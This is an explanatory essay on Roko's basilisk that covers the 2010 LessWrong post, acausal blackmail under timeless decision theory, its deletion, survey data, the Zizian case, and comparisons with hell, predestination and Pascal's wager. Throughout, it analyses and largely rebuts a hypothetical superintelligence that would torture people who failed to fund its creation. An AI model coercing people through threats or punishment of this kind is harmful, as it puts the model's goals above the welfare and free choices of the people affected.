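# Roko's Basilisk and Suffering Risks Compared with Hell and Damnation

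## What did Roko argue, and which doctrines is it compared with?

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future superintelligence would have reason to punish those who knew of it and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded a year earlier. The rationalist community formed around this forum. The argument is named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because on Roko's reasoning just understanding the argument puts a person in danger. Journalists, critics and scholars have since compared it to Christian teaching about hell, Pascal's wager and Calvin's doctrine of predestination. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats it as implicit religion, a scholarly term for secular commitments that take a religious form. Short retellings tend to omit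 details that affect how well these comparisons hold, including what Roko wanted readers to conclude.

### The altruist's burden

The basilisk post was a sequel to *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, in which Roko had complained a day earlier that the incentives for charity are wrong. Roko argued that markets pay people for being useful to strangers, but people who give away most of their income harm a few people close to them, such as friends, partners and children, for the sake of billions who each gain a tiny amount and never notice. Those few then retaliate by treating the giver as weird or pressing for less giving. Roko reported that an important figure in the movement to reduce existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good, had come under such pressure from a partner. Roko was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial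 Intelligence, the donation-funded research organisation that Yudkowsky had founded.

The sequel, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", appeared on 23 July. The trick was to buy a lottery ticket, having firmly resolved beforehand to give any winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch. Roko suggested that the donor has therefore met the obligation in full for the price of the ticket. The post is remembered almost entirely for Roko's explanation of why a donor might badly need such a way out.

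### From Newcomb's problem to a threat

The explanation draws on a family of puzzles in decision theory. The best known is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb in 1960. A reliable predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor forecast that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. You may take the opaque box or both. Your choice can't change the contents, so taking both seems to bring an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. Yet people who take both usually leave with $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking the opaque box alone yields an average of p × $1,000,000, and taking both yields $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Taking the opaque box alone has the higher average when p is above 0.5005.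 At 99 per cent reliability, the averages are $990,000 for the opaque box alone and $11,000 for both.

Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so its followers take both boxes. According to the LessWrong wiki, it is the most popular theory among working decision theorists. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) as an alternative. A TDT agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its reasoning wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. The predictor had to work through something like your reasoning to fill the box, so deciding to take one box also determines what it predicted. Yudkowsky's long paper on the theory postponed the formal statement of the algorithm, and LessWrong users in 2010 were arguing from an informal idea.

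TDT also changes what happens between two agents. In the wiki's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get $10 each, two who both defect get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $15 while the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, each gets more by defecting. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating is better. A causal decision theorist still defects, because their choice does not cause the copy's choice. Two TDT agents cooperate, provided that each knows the other is a TDT agent and knows that the other knows it. No signal has to pass between them, so they could cooperate at any distance, even if they lived centuries apart.

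Roko saw that the same link could be used to make a threat. The LessWrong wiki illustrates this with two characters, Alice, who lives first, and Bob, who lives later. Bob is an algorithm that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's exact source code and is certain that he will one day exist, so she can predict what he will do in either case. Bob cannot have sent her a message, yet she seems to have a reason to pay. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the threatener, with no causal influence passing between them.

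Whether Bob would punish Alice depends largely on how he makes decisions. If he followed causal decision theory, he would see no point in spending resources to punish her for a choice she had already made. Alice could read that in his code and keep her money. If he follows TDT, he recognises that Alice, by modelling him accurately, has in effect had a copy of his code in her head. Their decisions are then correlated, like those of two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, and he may have a reason to be the kind of agent that carries out the threat.

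Roko then put a benevolent AI in Bob's role. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. He had already called the proposal obsolete, but people at the institute and on the forum were still discussing it as a plan in 2010. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because more than 150,000 people die every day that it might have saved. It could not go back in time to hurry its makers, but it could be an AI they had reason to fear. Roko wrote that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.

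The likeliest targets of the threat are people who have thought the argument through, since they have the best chance of modelling the AI in their heads. The AI gains nothing by threatening someone who has never heard of existential risk, because that person cannot respond to the threat. Roko pictured a future of "fun and plenty" for people who ignored the whole problem and "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers", perhaps the less generous half. Giving more out of fear would not make a donor safe, because the AI has more reason to threaten people who respond to threats. Roko noted that it would then be even more likely to want to punish. If the donor had died in the meantime, the AI could punish a simulation. This would require the AI to reconstruct the person accurately and the person to regard a copy's pain as their own, which many people would not.

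### What Roko concluded

Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust and did not defend it, mocking it as "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". The serious point is that a utilitarian judges acts by the total welfare that results, and so could favour tormenting some thousands of donors if that brought forward a world without death or hunger.

Roko inferred from this that nobody should build such an AI. In the comments, Roko asked to "change the current proposed FAI content from CEV" to something that could not use negative incentives on people who work against existential risk. (FAI stands for Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that reliably preserves human values.) When another user objected that threats of torture would send a mob to storm the institute rather than bring in donations, Roko agreed: "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks."

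Roko claimed that if people build an AI on CEV, it will punish them. One could take that as a reason to give money or as a reason not to build the AI, and Roko took it as a reason not to build it. Many later accounts have this backwards. RationalWiki, a site critical of the rationalists, presents the argument in its article *Roko's basilisk* as a futurist version of Pascal's wager that urges people to weigh punishment against reward and then support the project with money. Still, the post is less clear-cut than its defenders sometimes suggest, because the lottery ticket was a way of meeting the AI's demand. When asked in the comments about carrying out the scheme, Roko answered "sure". Roko seems to have been arguing against the design while also seeking protection in case somebody built it anyway.

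### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's reply, partly in capital letters, called Roko an idiot. Yudkowsky argued that a distant superintelligence gains a motive to carry out blackmail only if its victims think about it in enough detail for the threat to reach them, so people should avoid thinking about it in that detail. He added that a sensible agent accepts every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignores all acausal blackmail. He also doubted that anyone, including himself, knew enough to get into Alice's position. Other commenters objected that an AI that already existed would only waste resources by punishing people for the past, and most users of the forum rejected Roko's argument.

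Within four hours, Yudkowsky deleted the post and its whole discussion and banned the topic. The ban lasted until October 2015. Roko left the site and removed all earlier posts and comments. Some months later, Roko returned to express regret at ever having come across the ideas behind the argument, and put the chance of harm at about one in 500.

Yudkowsky thought Roko's argument was wrong but deleted the post anyway, and later gave the fullest explanation on Reddit. An information hazard is information that can harm people who learn it or others, and Yudkowsky wrote that the post was close to a large class of possible information hazards. Some variant might work even though Roko's version did not, and readers had nothing to gain from seeing any of them. Yudkowsky wrote that the thought that an AI following CEV would torture people "never occurred to me for a fraction of a second". Yudkowsky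 was shocked instead that Roko, who believed the idea might endanger readers, had put it on the public internet.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the notice that Yudkowsky left in place of the post. He wrote that he had deleted it because it caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify the deletion even if everything in the post were false, "which is hopefully the case". "Hopefully" is less certain than the Reddit account, and in his first angry comment he had written of giving superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Yudkowsky evidently took the general class of ideas seriously in 2010, but he did not endorse Roko's scenario in either text.

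There is little evidence that the post harmed readers. Roko had mentioned one person at the institute who suffered "terrible nightmares". That person later described anxieties about acausal blackmail and simulations in general, which had come and gone without anything like a nervous breakdown. The anxieties predated the post, so they are not evidence of its effect on readers.

The ban failed to keep the idea quiet. RationalWiki became the main source on the affair for several years, magazines then covered it, and outsiders inferred from the censorship that rationalists believed the argument. The deleted threads had also contained most of the objections to the argument, so people frightened by it had trouble finding out what was wrong with it.

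### Hell, predestination and the wager

Roko himself used the phrase "a living hell", so the comparison begins with damnation. In Christian teaching, damnation is God's condemnation of a person to hell, which most of the Western tradition has understood as endless conscious punishment. The usual proof text is Matthew 25:46, which contrasts "eternal punishment" with "eternal life". Augustine argued in *The City of God* that "eternal" cannot mean temporary in the first phrase and endless in the second. Theologians distinguish the pain of loss, which is separation from God, from the pain of sense, traditionally fire, and the Catholic catechism names separation as the chief punishment. Defenders also hold that the sentence is just. Thomas Aquinas reasoned that a sinner turns away from an infinite good and so incurs an infinite loss. Roko, by contrast, granted from the start that the AI's punishment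 would be unjust, and he never claimed that it would last for ever. RationalWiki's editors read it as very large but finite.

Not all Christians accept endless torment. Annihilationists hold that the damned cease to exist, and cite Jesus's warning about the one who can "destroy both soul and body in hell" (Matthew 10:28). They consider the punishment eternal because it is irreversible, even though the suffering ends. Seventh-day Adventists teach this, and the Anglican evangelical John Stott cautiously defended it in 1988. Universalists believe that God will finally reconcile everyone, so any punishment after death is healing and temporary. Gregory of Nyssa hoped for this in the fourth century, and the Orthodox theologian David Bentley Hart argued for it at length in *That All Shall Be Saved* (2019). When critics call the basilisk a secular hell, they mean the hell of conscious torment, since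 the prospect of simply staying dead would not frighten people into donating.

Predestination concerns who goes to hell. John Calvin defined it in the *Institutes of the Christian Religion* (book III, chapter 21) as God's eternal decree about what will become of each person, by which "some are preordained to eternal life, others to eternal damnation". In Calvin's account, God made this decree before creation and without regard to anyone's conduct. He insisted on the last point against theologians who held that God chooses those he foresees will deserve salvation. Calvin thought the good life of the elect results from their election and cannot be the reason for it.

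Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued in the *Pensées* that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but everyone still has to live either as a believer or not. He reasoned that a believer risks something finite for a chance at an infinite reward, so even a small chance that God exists makes it rational to live as a believer.

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. They can be compared with hell even when nobody is threatening or punishing anyone.

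## Who called the basilisk a religious idea, and how did rationalists answer?

A few months after Yudkowsky banned discussion of the basilisk, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor compared it to horror fiction rather than religion. The LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces the passage, which describes an idea "so utterly Cuthulian" (after Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monstrous god) that LessWrong had to censor it to protect people's sanity. The editor added, "Yes they really do believe that", inferring this from Yudkowsky's angry comments. The passage later became a separate article, whose editors compared the idea to religion.

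### RationalWiki's god and prayer

By 2021 RationalWiki's editors had gone from calling the basilisk a futurist version of Pascal's wager to saying it resembled one, but they took the religious comparison well beyond Pascal. In *Roko's basilisk* they advise readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer", and say that much of the subject will then make more sense. The second swap is apt because someone who prays makes an offer to a being they cannot meet, trusting that it knows their mind. Acausal trade also needs two parties who know each other's minds without any contact. The editors describe Yudkowsky's institute as trying to make a "friendly local god happen before a bad local god happens".

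Their best parallel, in a footnote, is about how ignorance affects punishment. Many Christian and Islamic theologians have held that people who die without hearing of the true religion will be saved, or will get a chance to accept it, while people who heard the truth and rejected it go to hell. Roko's AI likewise threatens only people who know about it. But theologians usually excuse the ignorant as blameless, while Roko's AI spares them because threatening them would achieve nothing.

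Some LessWrong users, and not only hostile outsiders, used religious terms for the basilisk. Mitchell Porter, a regular commenter, described the threat as being sent to "transhuman hell", and another reader complained that the basilisk set up a "Rational Devil" opposite the superintelligence's "Rational Messiah". In 2020 Roko also compared the argument to Pascal's wager, and thought that both fail because another god or AI might punish the opposite behaviour.

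### Auerbach's column in Slate

David Auerbach took the story to a much larger audience in July 2014 with a column in Slate, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He filled it with religious language. He warns of eternal torment, uses the phrase "article of faith", and writes that for Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users the singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, "brings about the machine equivalent of God itself". Yet he never mentions hell, Pascal or Calvin. (The comparison with Calvin is Ed Simon's, in "Digital Calvinism".)

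Auerbach thinks that a group with "messianic ambitions", plenty of cash and no doubt that it is right will come to a bad end whatever its ideology. He writes that he worries less about the basilisk "than about people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". He had some grounds for this, since Yudkowsky had argued in 2007 that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to let a sufficiently large number of people get dust specks in their eyes.

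Roko had made much the same complaint when he mocked the AI's punishment as "oh-so-very utilitarian". Readers of the column would not guess this, because Auerbach calls the AI "somewhat malevolent". Roko's scenario was disturbing because his AI was benevolent. Auerbach's change also weakens the religious comparison he hints at. Christians who believe in hell have to explain how a good God could send anyone there, a problem that does not arise if the AI is malevolent.

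Auerbach's most interesting argument, quoted in the LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk*, is that anyone committed to timeless decision theory makes the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, while people who reject the theory have nothing to fear. RationalWiki's editors make a similar point with voodoo dolls, which harm only those who believe in them. On this view the basilisk is very unlike hell as preachers have described it, since preachers would be unlikely to tell unbelievers that their unbelief keeps them safe. Auerbach also asserts that "at least some of the LessWrong members" hold all the required beliefs, but the only evidence he gives is the censorship.

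### Adee and Singler on secular religion

In *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, published in Last Word on Nothing, the science journalist Sally Adee calls the basilisk "basically the deal offered by most religions": an omnipotent and benevolent superintelligence exists, and it will torture you for ever unless you believe in it and support its agenda. "Most religions" is too broad, since even within Christianity annihilationists and universalists offer no such deal. Adee also makes the torture eternal, which Roko did not. But her comparison is stronger because, like Roko, she pairs a benevolent being with a cruel punishment.

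Adee considers the argument "stupid". She takes more seriously the growth of belief in a godlike AI as organised religion declines and utilitarian ethics becomes more popular. She sees the basilisk as an uneasy combination of the two and suggests it may be a sign of what is coming. Her main example of an AI religion, Way of the Future, is weak evidence for a trend because the church had not yet worked out its tenets.

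Beth Singler, whom Adee interviewed, sets aside whether Roko's argument is valid and studies the forum as an anthropologist would study any community defending a moral boundary. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* she describes people who want to perfect human rationality and who define it against religion, "a derided object", and against the "Goddists" who practise it. She argues that the same people created a thought experiment that draws on older religious arguments, and that they expect the singularity to arrive as a being with a will of its own. She takes this as evidence that a group can openly reject religion and still return to its stories.

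Singler's reading could be right even if nobody believed in the basilisk, which makes it harder to answer than Auerbach's and also harder to test. A rationalist who insists that Roko was doing decision theory and not theology is drawing the boundary that she set out to study, so she can study the denial too. Her claim about a debt to religion is easier to check. Roko's immediate sources were secular. In March 2010, after a workshop at the institute, another LessWrong user, Stuart Armstrong, had described acausal blackmail as a consequence of Yudkowsky's decision theory. Any debt to Christianity must therefore have been indirect, through the wider culture. Any story about a very powerful being that punishes people may also look like theology, whatever its source.

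### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, gave the fullest rationalist answer in October 2015, when LessWrong lifted the ban. He explained that anyone with a few points of "karma", the site's measure of reputation, could publish a post there, and that publishing it did not mean anyone else agreed. Commenters had promptly rejected Roko's main claims. Bensinger complained that Auerbach had described LessWrong users as "freaked out" without asking how many believed the argument, and had then repeated a friend's remark that believing it might be a "referendum on autism".

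Bensinger then addressed the story that Roko had been raising funds. In Bensinger's view, critics had confused the statement "P implies Q" with the argument "P, therefore Q", where P is "people build this AI" and Q is "it punishes donors who hold back". Someone who says that P implies Q may believe neither and may, like Roko, be arguing against P. RationalWiki's editors had written that the basilisk was "an argument used" to win support but never named anyone who had used it that way. Other outlets then repeated the claim, which made it look confirmed. Bensinger pointed out that trying to extort money with a bad argument is a much more serious charge than owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

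Bensinger suggested that part of the trouble was a temptation to "round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope". This is a persuasive explanation of RationalWiki's mistake. Pascal's wager is an argument for becoming a believer, so an editor who already had it in mind would naturally assume that Roko wanted converts. The comparison can still hold, though, because two arguments can share a structure even if the people making them want opposite things. Bensinger also wanted readers to know that the underlying decision theory was an active academic problem, whatever they thought of the forum where Roko had posted.

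One commenter on his post agreed that almost nobody accepted Roko's argument exactly as written, but objected that many users found something similar plausible. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had found it plausible enough to ban discussion, when he could have said that just thinking about a future AI can't put anyone in danger. Another user compared the ban to routine precautions in engineering. Programmers add safeguards even when they see no flaw in their code, and German nuclear power stations train office staff not to cut themselves on paper. The first commenter replied that programmers find security holes by letting many experts look at the code, and that a ban prevents such scrutiny.

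The objection is good, and Bensinger largely conceded the facts behind it. He agreed that Yudkowsky had worried about unknown variants, and that LessWrong users held several unusual views about AI and decision theory. He denied that these views together imply the basilisk. RationalWiki's editors say that Yudkowsky and his forum "advocate almost all of the premises", and that may be fair, but the argument works only if all of them hold. A person can accept that two agents may cooperate without any contact and still deny that one can blackmail the other that way. Yudkowsky took this view in his first reply to Roko.

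### How many people believed or feared it?

The early evidence of distress is slight, consisting of one person's nightmares and Yudkowsky's mention of "at least some readers". Auerbach exaggerated it in a column, writing that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown", a description that the one known sufferer had rejected. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and long-standing LessWrong user, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously, and found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected when they knew no such people.

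Still, some people took the basilisk seriously. RationalWiki's editors report that they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers had emailed them for help, though they don't say how many. They also describe forum users trying to work out how to erase all trace of themselves, so that no future AI could reconstruct and torture them. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, said that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously.

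The best figures come from a community survey that ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports that 3,083 people took part, though only about half of them answered the main questions about the basilisk. ("Diaspora" refers to readers who had by then scattered to other blogs.) When asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 1,055 people (71.8 per cent) said no and 75 (5.1 per cent) gave a plain yes. Even that yes count may be too high, because eight of the 75 admitted elsewhere that they didn't know what the basilisk was, and a few per cent of people will say yes to almost anything in a survey. The organiser regretted not including an absurd question as a control.

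A further 339 people (23.1 per cent) said the argument was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. Bensinger was therefore right that the community rejected Roko's conclusion, but a substantial minority did find some merit in the reasoning, as his critic said.

The survey also asked about fear. Of 1,606 people who answered, 142 had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 189 had felt it "only because I worry about everything". Together they make up about a fifth. Their answers about the longest time they had spent worrying put this in proportion:

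| Longest spell of worry | People |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| An hour or less | 711 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or more | 13 |

Four of the last group had worried for years. On one question, 79 per cent of people denied ever feeling anxiety, but on the other only 47 per cent said they had never worried, presumably because many did not count a few uneasy seconds as anxiety. Respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were especially likely to have been anxious about the basilisk. Autism made much less difference, which is evidence against the remark that Auerbach passed on. RationalWiki's editors had guessed at the link with these disorders when they told frightened readers that a therapist would probably know about scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of moral or religious failure.

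The survey also bears on the charge that the institute profited from fear. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, as were people who had worried about the basilisk. But the believers had given $6,601 in all, about five per cent of reported donations, which was roughly proportional to their numbers. The most common donation among people who had worried was $10, although the AI in the argument would demand all their disposable income. The organiser suspected that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to worry about the basilisk, but the survey could not separate the effect of general worry about AI from that of the basilisk.

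These respondents chose to take part, and anyone the basilisk had frightened away from the community by 2016 would probably be missing, so the numbers can't establish how common the fear was among everyone who read Roko's argument. But they make it very unlikely that the community as a whole believed in a machine that would torture them, and they confirm that a small number of people suffered over the idea for a long time.

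### Ziz LaSota's reversed threat

In the same survey, 194 people judged arguments like the basilisk dangerous for social reasons, such as the chance that a cult might use them. Nine years later, the basilisk appeared in coverage of a group that many people called a cult. Beam (2025) profiled Ziz LaSota in the *New York Times* article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*. LaSota was a former member of the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area, and her followers became known as the Zizians. Six people had died in violence linked to the group. Prosecutors suggested that LaSota was the force behind the violence, but when the article appeared they had not charged her with carrying out any of the killings. Her lawyer in one case called her "wholly and unequivocally innocent".

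Beam reports that LaSota could not stop thinking about the basilisk. LaSota wrote on her blog that she had come to expect all the unfriendly AIs to band together and torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. This reverses Roko's threat, in which a benevolent AI punishes people who do too little to save the world. Her version is less like damnation, in which God condemns sinners, than like a persecution in which victorious devils take revenge on the righteous. Beam does not mention the difference, and explains the basilisk as a reason for engineers to drop everything and build the AI, which is the reading Bensinger had tried to correct ten years earlier.

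The case shows that basilisk-like ideas could seriously frighten somebody, but it is poor evidence that they led to violence. By Beam's account, the killings seemed to stem more from revenge and mental health problems than from ideology. Rationalists disagreed about how much blame their community deserved. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a hub of the movement, had gone on long walks with LaSota, who was agonising over whether her efforts to help with AI would backfire. Salamon thought that talk of AI bringing either utopia or everyone's death was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Yudkowsky blamed the early community's tolerance of strange people, some of whom "turned out to be genuinely crazy". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated a chance of about 55 per cent that LaSota would have led some other cult if she had never met the rationalists.

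### The basilisk as a weapon in 2026

Critics of people who warn about AI catastrophe were still using the basilisk in 2026. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, the programmer Carl Brown, who writes as Internet of Bugs, presents it as a glimpse of the "crazy" beneath the whole idea of superintelligence. He admits that some of the people he attacks reject every version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still shows what powers they credit to such a machine. He also repeats Auerbach's sentence about users on the point of breakdown. That July, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, quoted Brown at length and described the basilisk as "a vengeful God casting you into hell, nothing more, nothing less".

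Brown also argues that no machine that obeys the laws of physics could simulate a particular person accurately, because brains are chaotic systems in which differences too small to measure grow until prediction fails. If he is right, Roko's AI could not reconstruct dead donors to punish them. Internet of Bugs extends the argument to living people, saying that a superintelligence could not foresee how humanity would fight back, so nobody can be certain that it would win. But a chess program beats its opponents without knowing in advance which moves they will make. The people Brown is attacking also don't rely on the basilisk for their argument, since an AI could kill everyone without reconstructing anybody.

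## Does the basilisk work like Pascal's wager or Calvinist predestination?

Pascal and Roko both describe someone who must decide whether to give something up now because of what a powerful being might do later, so the similarity of their arguments can be tested with arithmetic. Predestination is harder to compare with the basilisk because Calvin denied that anyone could change God's decree by giving something up.

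### Pascal's table

Pascal left the *Pensées* unfinished, and scholars find several arguments in his pages about betting on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* lays out the famous one as a table in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability you give to God's existence. Wagering for God has an expected value of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite whenever p is above zero, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. Wagering against God has an expected value of p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Someone who gives God one chance in a trillion therefore has as much reason to wager for him as someone who thinks the odds are even. The argument fails only for someone who puts p at exactly zero. It doesn't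 need hell, because wagering for God would still have the higher expected value if f₂, the payoff for wagering against a God who exists, were only a mild disappointment.

Roko's AI offers donors no comparable reward. They get the same pleasant future as people who ignored the problem, and the punishment they avoid is huge but finite, so the probability matters again. Suppose, using made-up numbers for easy sums, that a person loses 1 unit by complying and 1,000 if punished, and that the chance of punishment for refusing is 1 per cent. The average loss is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units from refusing and 1 from complying, so complying looks right. It stops looking right once the probability falls below 1 in 1,000, but Roko's later estimate of 1 in 500 is still above that.

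RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* argues that the true figure is far lower, because about a dozen things must all be true for the threat to work, such as that the AI can copy you accurately and has no better use for its resources. Ten independent conditions, each with even odds, would together have a probability of 1 in 1,024. When a commenter thought even one in a billion was too high, Roko gave the Pascalian reply that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Those lives give an altruist a reason to reduce existential risk, but they don't make the donor's own punishment any larger.

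Roko's lottery ticket also has a counterpart in the philosophical literature on Pascal. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that if you resolve to wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins, your expected value is still infinite, because a tiny chance of an infinite reward has the same expected value as a large chance. The same is true of going out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway. Pascal's premises therefore don't single out belief as the best choice. With finite stakes, the lottery strategy fails because a one-in-ten-million chance of complying removes almost none of the danger. Roko therefore needed the many-worlds interpretation and an AI that would accept a donation in another branch as full compliance.

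### Rival gods and rival machines

Critics have long objected that Pascal's wager leaves out other possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason in the same way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie extended the point to Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. If one god rewards Christians for ever and another punishes them for ever, people can no longer use the infinite reward to decide what to do.

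Yudkowsky made the corresponding point about Roko's AI in the original discussion, saying that one could just as reasonably postulate an AI with the opposite aims. Let p be the probability that Roko's AI will punish people who refuse to help it, and q the probability that a rival AI will punish people who do. The expected loss is then 1 + 1,000q for complying and 1,000p for refusing. If p is 1 per cent and q is 0.95 per cent, these losses are 10.5 and 10. Refusing can therefore be the better choice even if the rival is slightly less likely than Roko's AI.

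This makes the objection stronger against Roko than against Pascal, because against Pascal it works only if the opposing gods are equally probable. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives reasons to doubt that they are. A god who punishes Christians seems to take more information to describe than the Christian God, because the description must include all of Christianity and more. The existence of billions of Christians may also be better evidence for one god than for the other. George Schlesinger proposed that when several gods all offer infinite rewards, you should bet on the most probable, so even a slight difference would decide the bet. But for the donor in the example, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point is no reason to pay.

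Pascal's defenders can also appeal to tradition. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. The journal article *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* goes further and argues that some people are blameless for considering only one religion, so a Jew or a Muslim could make the same wager for their own faith. Roko's AI lacks this support because nobody grew up in a tradition of believing in it.

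In the LessWrong discussion *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a commenter made a decent reply on Roko's side, pointing out that future AIs will not be random samples from all possible minds, so the objector needs to say which ones are likely. That seems right, and an AI that punishes its own makers would be an odd thing to build. But an AI that punishes the supporters of a competing project is not much stranger than Roko's. If several teams are racing, a donation to one hinders the others, so every donor gives some possible AI a reason to punish them.

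RationalWiki also applies the wager to the AI itself. The AI might be running inside a simulation that a more powerful AI built to test whether it would torture people. That possibility would give it a Pascalian reason not to torture anyone.

### Are large stakes the problem?

An argument can involve enormous stakes without being a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky complained that people confused the two in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), more than a year before Roko's post. He had remarked over lunch that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake, and somebody asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. He had heard the same comparison made about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

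Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's wager fails because the Christian God is extremely improbable and equally improbable gods offer the opposite payoff, not because the promised reward is so large. People who dismiss an argument as a "Pascal's wager" notice a large payoff, infer that the argument is supposed to work even at a tiny probability, and then conclude that the probability must be tiny without looking at the evidence for it.

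This argument defends claims that have some support apart from their stakes. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same argument about human extinction. People who work on AI safety told its author that the chance of extinction within a decade was 10, 20 or 50 per cent. The author's own guess was about 1 per cent, an ordinary number to reason about and roughly the share of Americans in prison or jail. The basilisk lacks such support. Its probability rests on a chain of guesses, and the rival AIs offer the opposite payoff, so it has both faults Yudkowsky found in Pascal's wager. He could therefore consistently worry about AI while dismissing the basilisk.

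Not everyone accepts his diagnosis. Under a 2013 repost, *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a commenter argued that the problem is the payoffs. Rival gods won't cancel exactly, he wrote, so anyone who puts no limit on how much an outcome can be worth will end up serving whichever god promises most. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post admitted that he would still think the wager a bad deal if a source he trusted completely told him that the only options were the Catholic God or none. I suspect that most people who laugh at the basilisk would likewise still dismiss it if someone ruled out the rival AIs.

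### A threat that depends on its victim

An AI that punishes people to get donations has to consider whether a threat would work, so the probability of punishment is not fixed, as we have assumed so far, like the existence of God in Pascal's table. Suppose a donation is worth 50 units to the AI and it loses 5 by punishing someone. If a donor gives in to threats, the AI gains 50 and never has to punish. If a donor would refuse regardless, the AI gains nothing by threatening and loses 5 if it carries out the threat. It therefore has no reason to threaten a firm refuser, whose chance of punishment drops from 1 per cent to roughly zero. Refusing then involves no loss, while giving in still means losing 1.

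This reverses the earlier answer only if three conditions hold. The AI must be able to tell firm refusers from people who would eventually give in. If it can't, it may do best to threaten everyone and punish all who hold out. It must also care only about what the threat achieves, since a vengeful AI, or one that had committed itself to punishing refusers, would do so regardless. Finally, the refusal must be real, which is hard for a frightened person. If r is the chance that the AI punishes a firm refuser anyway, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000r, so refusing is better than giving in only when r is below 1 in 1,000.

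According to RationalWiki, an AI that fails to predict your refusal doesn't have a good enough copy of you to punish. This answers the worry about misjudgement for people who are dead when the AI arrives, whom it could punish only through a copy, but not for living donors, whom it could punish directly.

Pascal's unbeliever has no such way out, because in Pascal's table, being stubborn doesn't make God less likely to exist or hell less likely to await. This is the main difference between the basilisk and Pascal's wager.

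The Alignment Forum's article on the basilisk contains Yudkowsky's fullest case against the threat, from 2014. He begins with an objection that commenters had raised in 2010, that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. He concedes that this objection is not conclusive, because anyone who thinks rational agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has already rejected the simplest version of the reasoning behind it.

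Yudkowsky also argued that a victim would have to understand the AI's reasoning extremely well to rule out a bluff. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and complied, and it could then skip torturing anyone who hadn't. He thought nobody could gain that understanding even by trying, and compared the problem to Lovecraft's monster, about which you would need detailed knowledge "before Cthulhu starts trying to eat your soul".

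The remaining defence is a policy of refusing all blackmail. But the AI might commit to its threat first, leaving the victim to choose between giving in and suffering. Yudkowsky has discussed such races to commit, though in the context of bargaining, not the basilisk. Suppose that $5 is a fair share and the other player demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy player then averages slightly less than $5, since 6 × 5/6 = 5, and gains nothing by committing early. The drawback is that both players get nothing whenever he refuses.

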